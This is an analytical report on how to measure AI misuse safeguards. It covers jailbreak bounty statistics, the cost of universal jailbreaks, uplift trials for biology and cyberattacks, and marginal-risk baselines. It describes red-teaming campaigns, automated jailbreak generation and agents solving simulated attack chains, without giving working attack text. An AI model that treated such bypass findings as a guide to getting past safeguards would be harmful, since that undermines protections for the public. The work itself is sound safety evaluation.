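The production version withstood about 1,736 hours of testers' work, with a top prize of $35,000. It refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic, far less than the 2025 prototype. The evidence that it is also harder to break than the other three designs is weaker than the falling rates in the table make it look. Even if the first and last designs were equally strong, there would be about a 15% chance that the last accounted for at most one of their 14 combined finds. Anthropic also changed the prizes, the protected model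 and half of the questions between tests, which makes the rates harder to compare.

A footnote in the same paper may matter more to a regulator than the table, because it reports that experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks in the third design, with substantial effort and automated tools. Bounty participants had found none in more than half a million attempts, so a clean result from one group of testers didn't carry over to a better-equipped group.

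### Searches that end without a find

Most searches fail, and leaving them out makes a safeguard look weaker than it is. Survival studies in medicine have the same problem, because some patients are still alive when the study ends. Statisticians call such cases censored, meaning that the event had not happened by a known time. For a safeguard, the event is a tester's first success, so a search that ends after 40 hours without one is censored at 40 hours.

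Suppose eight testers attack a system for up to 40 hours each. Three succeed, after 6, 14 and 30 hours. Two give up after 10 and 20 hours, and three reach the limit. The three successes took 17 hours on average, but it would be wrong to report that the system takes 17 hours to break. The standard method, called the Kaplan–Meier estimator, updates the share of testers still without a success each time someone succeeds, counting only those still searching at that moment:

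7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 = 0.55.

So an estimated 45% of such testers would succeed within 40 hours. The median time to succeed is longer than 40 hours, but the test was too short to find out how much longer.

Cunningham and colleagues report average discovery times for successful attacks only, such as 27 hours for the four universal jailbreaks in their oldest design. They also note that the fastest high-risk find took longer against the production version, at 30 hours, than against any other. But the production version had only one such find, and the fastest of 13 finds will usually take less time than a single find, even if the systems are equally strong. For this reason, the paper sensibly uses finds per attempt as its main measure.

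When each tester makes several searches, for example on different kinds of misuse, an analyst should draw a separate curve for each person. If the hours are pooled, a reader cannot tell one brilliant tester from ten average ones. A regulator needs both the median tester's time, which represents a typical skilled attacker working alone, and the fastest tester's time, which indicates how soon the first bypass may appear. The fastest time should be reported with the number of testers, because an early success is more likely when more people are testing. If one tester typically needs 46 hours and the chance of success is the same in every hour, the first of ten such testers will typically succeed in under five hours.

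The same analysis can test whether a fix worked. The developer should assign testers at random to the old or the new version. If the same people attack the old version first, what they learn helps them attack the new one, and the fix looks less effective than it is.

### No find in 3,000 hours

Anthropic reported that participants in its first bounty spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. If participants find such jailbreaks at a constant rate per hour, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/3,000, or about 1 per 1,000 hours. The result is therefore compatible with a safeguard that would yield anywhere from zero to 10 universal jailbreaks, on average, in 10,000 hours of similar effort by the public. Lowering the bound to 1 per 10,000 hours would have required 30,000 hours without a find, which would cost about $600,000 at the bounty's average payout of about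 $20 an hour.

Sharma and colleagues estimated the number of hours by dividing the usage logs into blocks of time, counting the blocks in which each person was active, and adjusting the totals using participants' own reports. Their average estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Over that interval, the upper bound falls from 0.9 to 0.4 finds per 1,000 hours. They warn that self-reports may have inflated the total, which would make the safeguard look stronger than it is.

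The assumption of a constant rate is the weakest part of this calculation, because people differ greatly in skill. If one person in 500 could break a system given 20 hours, and nobody else ever could, a bounty with 183 participants would have a 69% chance of including no such person. It would then find nothing even if everyone worked ten times as long, while a product with a million users would have 2,000 people able to break it. In this case, the strength of the evidence depends on the number of testers and hardly at all on their hours. By the rule of three, 183 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 1.6% among similar people who put in similar time.

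Those 183 people spent about 26 hours each on average. One of the universal jailbreaks in the 2026 study took 100 hours to find. A bounty made up of many short searches could easily miss such an attack, even if the searches total several thousand hours.

Ideas also build on each other, so the success rate tends to rise during a search. In the public challenge, all four complete successes came in the last two of seven days. With equal effort each day and a constant success rate, that would happen less than 1% of the time. Prize money announced on the third day may have contributed to the late successes, and participants also needed time to work through eight questions. If the challenge had ended after the fifth day, it would have recorded about 2,600 hours without a complete success, assuming even effort.

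The safeguards and the models also change. A developer may retrain a classifier or loosen it after complaints about false alarms, and each change makes earlier measurements of expert hours less relevant. New attack tools have the same effect. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A safeguard that took experts days to break in 2025 might now take them a few hours, plus the cost of computing.

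### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) measures effort in dollars and reports that two of four leading models broke for less than $300 each. It combined known building blocks into 1,000 random attacks and counted an attack as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one area, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. The price is roughly the cost of one attempt, multiplied by the number of attacks an attacker would try before finding a universal one and by the number of attempts needed to test each attack.

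The estimated cost of a jailbreak depends heavily on how the attacker is assumed to work. For cyberattacks with Grok 4.5, dividing the money spent by the number of finds gives $24. An attacker who screens each attack on eight requests and confirms the promising ones on about a hundred would pay $206. One who runs the full test on every attack would pay $954. The second and third figures also include a correction for near-duplicates, because ten small variations on one idea are less of a weakness than ten different ideas. All three figures describe the same safeguard, so a regulator can compare models using any one of these methods but shouldn't treat any of the figures as the market price of a jailbreak.

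Timm and colleagues treat the price of a universal jailbreak as censored when they fail to find one, and report a lower bound of $14,200. They are 95% confident that, if one exists, an attacker using their procedure would have to spend at least that much to find it. This is a good way to report finding no jailbreak, but the bound applies only to their procedure, which excluded attacks that adapt to the model's responses. Those attacks are often the most powerful. FAR.AI's tests also found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, though the Institute had earlier needed only six hours to develop one for cyberattacks. At an assumed $200 an hour, six hours of expert time would cost $1,200, far less than the $14,200 bound. Both results may be right, since OpenAI updated its safeguards between the two tests.

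Finding no universal jailbreaks for biological weapons in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is much weaker evidence of safety than a bound of $14,200 suggests. FAR.AI's automated judge missed a third of the biology answers that people had labeled as successful attacks. With that error rate, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67% on average, below the 75% bar. Attacks could still reach the bar, since Grok 4.3 had ten universal jailbreaks for biology under the same rules.

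### Experts, novices and paid testers

Regulators often worry most about novices, but nearly all the data come from experts. The UK AI Security Institute expects that a novice would take "far longer" than seven hours to develop a similar attack. It gives no factor for converting expert time to novice time, and a single factor may not exist, because some novices would never succeed.

FAR.AI's results give a rough idea of how much skill helps an attacker. Besides the 1,000 random attacks, one experienced red-teamer put together 500 from the same building blocks. On Grok 4.5, 6% of the random attacks and 77% of the expert's were universal. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 2% and 46%. Expertise therefore raised the share by a factor of about 12 on Grok and 26 on Gemini. Both searches used FAR.AI's software, though, and a novice would first have to find it or build something like it.

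A direct experiment would give novices and experts the same system and the same time limit. Suppose experts succeed about once every seven hours, and ten novices spend 40 hours each without succeeding. Those 400 hours imply that novices succeed at most once every 133 hours, so experts are at least 19 times as fast. The experiment should let novices use other AI models, as some participants in Anthropic's first bounty did, because such help may narrow the gap from year to year.

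Professional testers also have advantages that few criminals share. The law firm Burges Salmon notes that the Institute had deep, non-public access when it tested OpenAI's biological safeguards, including versions of the models trained only to be helpful. The Institute's red team also has its own automated attack software, which reporters saw in use for The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). A time of six hours excludes the months spent building such tools. Most attackers would therefore need longer than the Institute's testers, so a regulator can use the Institute's times as a cautious estimate. A hostile state may need less time, because it could build similar tools and would not have to stop at the end of a testing round.

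Bounties have the opposite weakness, since participants choose how hard to work. The first bounty paid about $20 an hour on average and the public challenge about $15, well below what a good security consultant earns. Someone with a valuable jailbreak might prefer to sell it or keep it. Participants also work toward the payout rule, and in the first bounty many of the best-scoring reports exploited the grading system, for instance with long answers that collected points without being especially useful. A bounty in which no one finds a bypass is better evidence if the prize is large compared with what the bypass would be worth to a criminal.

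### Discovery, copying and fixes

All these figures measure the effort needed to discover a bypass. Copying a published one can take almost no effort, as with the 10-minute attack in the Institute's comparison. If discovery costs $14,000 and copying costs $10, a lone attacker pays about $14,000, but a thousand who share the method pay an average of $24 each. A high discovery cost therefore protects the public only if the finder keeps the method private or the developer blocks it. Anthropic pays for reports of universal jailbreaks and hires outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for methods in circulation, which helps with both.

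Attackers can also copy part of an existing attack. FAR.AI notes in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that some successful attacks used building blocks that anyone could find in about 15 minutes with a search engine. Companies tend to block exact copies of well-known attacks, so an attacker usually has to adapt the idea, which takes more effort than copying but much less than starting from scratch.

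A regulator should ask for repair times as well as discovery times, because a jailbreak works only until the developer fixes it. Suppose the public finds three universal jailbreaks a month, at random times. At least one is available about 10% of the time if each fix takes one day, and about 75% of the time if each takes two weeks. Cutting the repair time from two weeks to one day therefore reduces availability as much as making jailbreaks 14 times as hard to find.

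Public data on repair times are scarce. Burges Salmon reports that OpenAI fixed two flaws in its ChatGPT agent within one business day of hearing about them from the US government's testers. Those security flaws let an outsider take over a user's session, and a developer can often repair such flaws with an ordinary software update. Fixing a jailbreak may require retraining a classifier and then checking that it still lets legitimate requests through. After the six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5, OpenAI made several updates, but a configuration problem kept the Institute from verifying the final version.

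A developer can start fixing a bypass only after learning of it. Gleave and his co-authors argue that companies need effective channels for outside researchers to report what they find. Criminals won't use these channels, so the repair time for reported jailbreaks is a lower bound on how long an unreported one stays open. Once someone publishes a bypass for an open-weight model, anyone with a copy of the model can use it indefinitely, and a regulator can use the hours it took to discover only to estimate how long the protection was likely to last.

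## Trials that measure uplift with human participants

Uplift is how much an attacker gains from bypassing a safeguard, and it can't be inferred from the effort the bypass takes. Researchers measure it with randomized trials like those that test medicines. They randomly assign volunteers either to a group that may use AI models or to a control group with ordinary tools, such as a search engine. Both groups then attempt the same task.

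Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a 72-hour contest in which about 73% of 120 teams with AI agents solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of 958 human-only teams. Teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the teams themselves. A randomized trial balances traits such as talent and persistence across the groups on average.

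Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they choose a harmless task that calls for similar skills. Graders should score the results without knowing which participants had access to AI. This doesn't remove every bias, because the participants themselves know whether they have access and may try harder or give up sooner as a result.

### Active Site's laboratory trial

By early 2025, leading models were beating most experts on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a co-author of the Active Site trial writing for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It was unclear whether beginners could use such knowledge to do laboratory work.

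*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a trial with 153 participants who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they spent four hours each weekday in a laboratory run by Active Site, a research organization. They worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff told them what to achieve but not how to do it.

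An independent statistician assigned 77 people to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone had already taken the same four-hour course on using AI. Couriers mixed the two groups' samples before grading, so the graders couldn't tell which group had made them. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, which kept them from choosing the most striking result afterwards.

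Success meant completing the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the control group (6.6%) succeeded. The risk ratio, which is the AI group's success rate divided by the control group's, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with effects of AI ranging from cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by about 2.6.

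In the AI group, 68.8% of participants succeeded at growing cells in culture, one of the core tasks, compared with 55.3% of the control group. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in AI's favor would occur about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the gap was wider (79.7% to 62.5%) and statistically significant. Leaving out dropouts can undo the benefit of random assignment, for example if struggling participants quit one group more readily than the other. But the two groups lost similar numbers to dropout or missed sessions, 13 and 12, so that bias is probably small. The larger worry is that Hong and colleagues tested four tasks separately. If AI had no effect on any of them and the results were independent, at least one would look this favorable about a fifth of the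 time.

Hong and colleagues also fitted a single statistical model to all five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there is an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the registered outcome. It also assumes that the tasks are similar enough for results on one to inform estimates for another.

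Results on partial progress also favored the AI group. Hong and colleagues split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group reached 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches step five of a task has also passed steps one to four. An analysis that allows for this put the probability that AI helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. The AI group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. A regulator should treat these results the way doctors treat evidence that a drug lowers cholesterol, as an encouraging sign that it may prevent heart attacks but not a substitute for counting them.

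### What a small trial can rule out

A trial's power is its chance of finding a statistically significant difference when a real effect of a given size exists. Active Site assumed that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish the core tasks, in which case about 75 people per group would give 90% power. Subject experts and forecasters with strong track records were also too optimistic, predicting 12% and 27%. Hong and colleagues calculate that, because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

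The number of people needed in each group for 80% power is roughly

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²,

where *p*₀ is the control group's success rate and *p*₁ the AI group's. To detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial needs 7.84 × 0.176 / 0.0044, or about 320 people per group. Active Site had fewer than a quarter of that. A statement that AI made "no significant difference" is therefore true of this trial, but a developer who presents it as proof of no uplift is claiming something the trial could not show.

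In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that uplift trials should put avoiding missed dangers ahead of avoiding false alarms, the reverse of the usual priority in behavioral science, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They want trials to have 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would matter for safety. When a trial finds no significant difference, they want an equivalence test. The researcher first sets a margin, the largest uplift that would still count as negligible, and may claim negligible uplift only if the whole confidence interval falls inside it. For safety, only the upper end of the interval matters, because a model that makes attackers less effective is not a safety concern.

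The upper end of Active Site's interval is 2.62, so the result would fail a margin of 2 but pass a margin of 5, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of an effect that matters. However, Active Site designed the trial to detect an improvement, and anyone who picks a margin after seeing the result can pick one that gives the answer they want.

Setting a margin means deciding how much extra risk is tolerable, and forecasters can help with that. In a survey from the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, respondents thought that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. If they are right, a margin of 5 is far too large for a harm as severe as a pandemic.

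A trial with a strict margin needs many participants when few people succeed at the task. Suppose AI makes no difference, 6.6% of each group succeeds, and the regulator wants to rule out a 50% increase. The trial would need roughly 1,100 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling it out. If half of each group succeeded, about 80 people per group would be enough. Researchers can therefore run a much smaller trial by choosing an easier task, but the result may not carry over to harder ones.

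### Larger gains on written tasks

Two studies of written and computer-based work found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices worked on difficult biology problems from eight test collections, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The paper reports that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate" than those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The UK AI Security Institute asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Those who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (interval 2.8 to 7.9).

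Both figures are odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.25. An odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's. If *p*₀ is the control group's success rate, the conversion is

risk ratio = odds ratio / (1 − *p*₀ + *p*₀ × odds ratio).

The same odds ratio of 4.7 can describe very different situations.

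| Success rate without AI | Success rate with AI | Risk ratio | Extra successes per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8.8% | 4.4 | 7 |
| 20% | 54% | 2.7 | 34 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 | 32 |

The odds ratio is close to the risk ratio when success is rare, but much larger when success is common. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported the Institute's result as "almost five times more likely", which would be about right only if very few people in the internet group had succeeded. The Institute's account gives the odds ratio without the two success rates, so a reader can't convert it to a risk ratio. Zhang and colleagues do give the rates: accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, so the novices with AI were about three and a half times as accurate, rather than 4.16 times. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of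 the field, repeats the 4.16 figure.

The table also shows why a regulator needs both success rates. The number of people who become able to do harm depends on the extra successes, which are fewest where the risk ratio is largest.

The ratio of success rates is infinite when someone with AI succeeds and nobody in the control group does. Vaccaro and colleagues propose to treat an infinite ratio as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the closest scrutiny. But if one of ten people with AI succeeds and none of ten without it does, the ratio is infinite because of one person, who was equally likely to have been assigned to either group. The flag is therefore a good reason to run a larger trial, but it is weak evidence that the model gives people a new way to cause harm.

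The study by Zhang and colleagues also had a weaker design than Active Site's. Ten people answered the written and multiple-choice questions, which make up six of the eight collections, and they alternated between working with and without AI. Alternating accounts for differences in ability, but ten people are a small sample for claims about novices in general. The study's widely quoted finding is that novices with AI beat experts on three of four tests, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

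### Why laboratory and written results differ

The results of the two kinds of study differ less than their headlines suggest. Zhang and colleagues report an interval that converts to a risk ratio of about 2.4 to 5.3, which slightly overlaps the laboratory trial's interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The best estimates are still far apart, at about 3.5 and 1.4 respectively.

Part of the difference comes from what participants have to do. On a written test, they can hand in the model's answer. Zhang and colleagues found signs that many answers contained text written by a model, and on most tests the best AI model alone outscored the novices it was helping, so a written trial may mostly measure how well the model does the task. In a laboratory, participants have to handle the equipment and notice when an experiment is going wrong. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*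 (2025), a pilot study with employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that skill is often a greater barrier than knowledge for untrained people in biology. Both groups in Active Site's trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which seems to support this.

Bad advice from the models is another explanation, with different consequences for policy. On the task that required exact genetic designs, the models often gave Active Site's participants wrong answers. The AI group requested its first materials sooner, but they were correct no more often. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes an analysis of the participants' chats by the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the research institute RAND. The analysis found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. Models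 from 2026 gave more accurate advice.

The weak laboratory result may hold for years if it was due to participants' lack of hands-on skills, because better text doesn't teach those skills. But if it was due to wrong answers from the model, a trial of the next model could give a different result. The evidence from the chats makes this second explanation hard to dismiss, so a regulator should be slow to rely on the 2025 result for a 2026 model.

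The participants may also have used the models poorly. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong. Heavier users did somewhat better at cell culture, but the difference could easily be chance. The UK AI Security Institute mentions internal laboratory studies in which novices succeeded at hard tasks with AI, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. This could be because better use brings more uplift or, more simply, because determined people both ask more questions and finish more experiments. Random assignment to AI doesn't show which explanation is right, because nobody assigned people to use it heavily.

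### Planning trials and Anthropic's safeguards

Early uplift trials were small and dealt with plans on paper. Vaccaro and colleagues report each trial's result as the average score with AI divided by the average score without it. In a 2024 RAND study, in which 15 teams planned biological attacks, the ratio was 0.94. In OpenAI's trial of the same year, which had 100 participants in four groups of 25, it was 1.15. Neither result was statistically significant. Much of the early reassurance about AI and biological weapons came from these studies, but they were too small to give it much support.

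In 2025 Anthropic used a trial of this kind to help decide what protections Claude Opus 4 needed. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with either basic internet resources or the internet and a version of Claude without safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that the groups had 8 to 10 people each and that the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The group with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.5 times as high as the control group, a significant difference. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company concluded that it could not rule out the level of uplift that requires its stricter protections, known as AI Safety Level 3, and released the model with them.

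If a plan's average score rises from 20 to 50 out of 100, the ratio is 2.5, but both plans might still fail, so the ratio doesn't show that 2.5 times as many people could carry out the plan. Results from such small groups also vary a lot. Vaccaro and colleagues list a statistically significant ratio of 2.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one planning trial and a ratio of 1.5, which was not significant, in a later one.

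The trial was still good enough for the decision Anthropic made. Anthropic asked whether it could rule out serious uplift, and with 8 to 10 people per group it almost certainly couldn't unless the model was useless. Under that standard, a small trial leads to more protection. If Anthropic had instead required proof of serious uplift before acting, the same small trial would have made it more likely to release the model with weaker safeguards. A regulator that doesn't state the burden of proof therefore lets the developer influence the outcome through the size of the trial.

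A more recent trial shows the value and limits of a stated threshold. The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Anthropic would have considered the result notable if the group with the model averaged fewer than 1.8 failures. The 12 people in that group averaged 4.3, compared with 6.6 for ten people who used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. They also did significantly better than the six people who had only the internet. The model therefore gave real uplift, but the group's average was still well above the threshold.

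The threshold applies to the average participant, but an attack needs only one good protocol. No participant produced a complete protocol, and the best one had two critical failures. By itself, zero successes among 12 people is compatible with a success rate of up to 22% among similar biologists. Anthropic warns that a large gap would remain between a perfect protocol and carrying it out. This gap is a fair reason for calm about the result, although no trial with experts in a laboratory has yet measured it.

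### Trials of cyberattacks

The best trial outside biology is in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study that the UK AI Security Institute commissioned. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people of differing skill attempted three simulated attacks, each a chain of tasks. Half of them had access to AI. Most estimates of uplift were not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder chains with or without AI.

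AI raised completion of the easiest chain by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among people with technical backgrounds. The gain for novices was largest on the opening questions, so AI may have helped mainly by getting beginners started and keeping them interested. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift. This effect could matter more than its size suggests, because a tool that draws new people into hacking changes the number of attackers as well as their success rate.

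Newer models had made the result out of date before RAND published it in May 2026. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets Claude work on a computer by itself, using models available that April. It solved each challenge in under an hour, while human participants had been given eight hours, and the full set cost less than $20. The prompts contained no real hacking knowledge, and the researchers intervened mainly when a process got stuck.

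This retest is stronger evidence about current risk than the trial it followed, even though it had no novices or control group and so isn't an uplift trial. Once a model can do the whole task, a person only needs to be able to install and start it, so measuring how well people work with a chatbot adds little. However, the simulated targets had no defenders, and the same models also help people protect real systems. Neither study measures whether attackers would gain more than defenders.

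### Results that age quickly

Active Site's trial ended in August 2025, and the paper appeared in February 2026. METR counts four new leading models released during the trial. Participants got GPT-5 with about two weeks left and Claude Opus 4.1 with a few days left, so the result describes a mixture of models, most of them out of date by the end. By June 2026, Anthropic believed that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A trial of beginners using 2025 models neither supports nor contradicts that judgment.

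Time and staff limit such trials more than money does. According to the METR post, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which is within the range for a good written biology test, but it took a team of four more than a year. The post's author proposes running a large trial about twice a year and using the results to check the cheaper written tests that developers run on every model. This schedule suits a model that a company can still restrict, but not an open-weight release, because the company must be able to tighten safeguards if the next trial finds more uplift.

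Vaccaro and colleagues would also use a regression, a formula fitted to past results, to predict a new model's uplift from its scores on written tests. Researchers would then need human trials only for spot checks and worrying predictions. The idea is sensible, but written tests in 2025 pointed to large uplift in the laboratory, and the Active Site trial found little. A formula fitted to a handful of trials would have to account for when test scores carry over to laboratory work, and researchers still disagree about when they do.

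### Volunteers and attackers

Active Site's participants received hourly pay and a bonus for finishing the study. They could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and they used the models only during sessions. An attacker would face none of these limits and might care far more about succeeding. Such trials could understate or overstate the uplift an attacker would get, because uplift is a difference between two groups. Determined people might do much better with only the internet too, in which case AI could add less for them than for a volunteer. The Active Site trial also made some things easier than they would be for an attacker, since it supplied a working laboratory and did not require participants to obtain materials.

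Novices may also be the wrong people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than beginners, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. Active Site found no clear sign that prior experience changed AI's effect on participants' cell culture work, but it had recruited almost nobody with much experience. METR's post calls for trials with teams of experts, but notes that experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define. Trials so far provide very little evidence for a regulator worried about a small group of trained scientists.

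Average uplift can also obscure a large effect on a few people. If AI does nothing for 95% of participants and makes the other 5% ten times as likely to succeed, the average uplift is modest. A trial with 77 people in the AI group would include about four from that 5%, too few to identify. Yet they may be the people most likely to complete a long project alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose scoring how similar a harmless stand-in task is to the dangerous one and checking whether uplift on the stand-in predicts uplift on the dangerous task. But that check requires measuring uplift on the dangerous task, which the stand-in was meant to avoid. Researchers could test the method on pairs of harmless tasks and hope that it extends to weapons. The minimum correlation that Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, 0.25, is also low, because at that level uplift on the stand-in would account for only about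 6% of the variation in uplift on the real task.

### Trials with safeguards switched on

The models in the Active Site trial ran without safety classifiers, and Anthropic's trials used versions of Claude without safeguards. These trials therefore measure how much the models help participants when safeguards are absent. They do not test the safeguards, so the 5.2% success rate in the Active Site trial is not evidence that a developer's classifiers are effective.

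Some participants in other trials did encounter safeguards. In RAND's cyber trial, half of the people with AI had a model refuse to answer, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-up requests. Refusals evidently slowed people down. But RAND's published summary mentions no group with unsafeguarded models, so we can't tell from it how much uplift the refusals prevented. The small effects in that trial could mean that the models would have helped little even without safeguards, or that the safeguards reduced how much they helped.

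Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty in getting past safeguards. This shows that safeguards rarely got in the way of the kind of work tested, which is relevant if a developer claims to block it. Their stronger conclusion, that safeguards "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use, goes beyond the evidence. Participants may have met difficulties without mentioning them, and many of the questions came from ordinary biology tests that a safeguard may have had no reason to block.

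To measure how much uplift a safeguard removes, a trial needs one group with ordinary tools, one with the safeguarded model and one with the unsafeguarded model. Suppose 10% of the first group succeed, 14% of the second and 30% of the third. The unsafeguarded model then adds 20 percentage points and the safeguarded model adds 4, so the safeguard removes 80% of the uplift. None of the trials described here has all three groups.

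Such a trial would be hard to run well. Because the stand-in task is harmless, a good classifier would allow it, and the safeguarded group might get nearly as much help as the unsafeguarded one. To prevent this, the developer would have to retrain the classifier to block the stand-in task, and the trial would then test a slightly different safeguard from the deployed one. Novices might also give up after a few refusals, while a real attacker could copy a published jailbreak. Giving some participants a working jailbreak, under supervision, would show how much protection remains once a method has spread. The groups would also need to be large, because the share of uplift removed depends on two differences, each with a margin of error. With groups the size of Active Site's, the estimated share could fall anywhere from 0% to 100%.

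## Comparisons with other models and ordinary tools

Restricting a model protects people only from help that attackers can't get elsewhere. Suppose that 30% of people who attempt a certain cyberattack would succeed with one model and 28% with another. If a regulator withdraws the first model and every attacker switches to the second, the success rate falls by two percentage points, which is the first model's marginal risk. The regulator can weigh only that reduction against what lawful users lose, unless some attackers would give up instead of switching.

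Marginal risk entered AI policy through the debate over open-weight models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, defined it as the extent to which such models increase misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow. They examined seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation and biological weapons, and found that most past studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their method:

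1. Specify the threat model.
2. Analyze the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Analyze the existing defenses.
4. Present evidence of the risk that releasing the model would add.
5. Analyze how hard it would be to defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

A comparison between two models contributes mainly to the fourth step. The steps on defenses can change the conclusion, since a model that writes better phishing emails adds little harm if filters catch them. The conclusion can also go out of date. In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, based on experience with earlier technology, but they expected the risk to change as models and defenses improved.

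The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidelines, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), cover only the misuse risk that a model adds.

### The choice of baseline

The same model can have a large or a small marginal risk, depending on the baseline. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser and scores how far it gets toward a working attack. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%, and GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 21.4%. Mythos Preview therefore adds 35.8 percentage points over GLM-5.2, but only 16.5 over GPT-5.5. CAISI had switched off classifiers and similar safeguards on the closed models, so the 16.5-point figure assumes an attacker who has already got past GPT-5.5's safeguards.

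| Baseline | What the difference measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, only books and ordinary software | All the help that AI gives | Few attackers are this limited |
| Web search | What AI adds to public information | Search engines now show AI answers too |
| Older models | What the newest generation adds | The older models may already be too dangerous |
| Open-weight models | What attackers gain over something nobody can withdraw | The largest ones are hard to run |
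| Rivals' current models as sold | What attackers gain if they can't bypass the rivals' safeguards | Changes with every release and safeguard update |
| Rivals' current models after a bypass | What attackers gain if they can | One company's weak safeguards excuse another's |

For a decision about a single closed model, the best baseline is usually the strongest open-weight model, because no regulator can take it away from attackers. A regulator may also be able to restrict rivals' closed models, so treating them as permanently available is partly a policy choice. California's SB 53 avoids this problem by excluding other AI models from its baseline.

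Using an open-weight model as the baseline can overstate what a beginner could do without the restricted model. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that running and adapting the largest open-weight models takes a lot of computing power and expertise, and conclude that well-resourced attackers pose most of the risk from such models. A beginner could pay a hosting company to run the model, but the company might notice the misuse.

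### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

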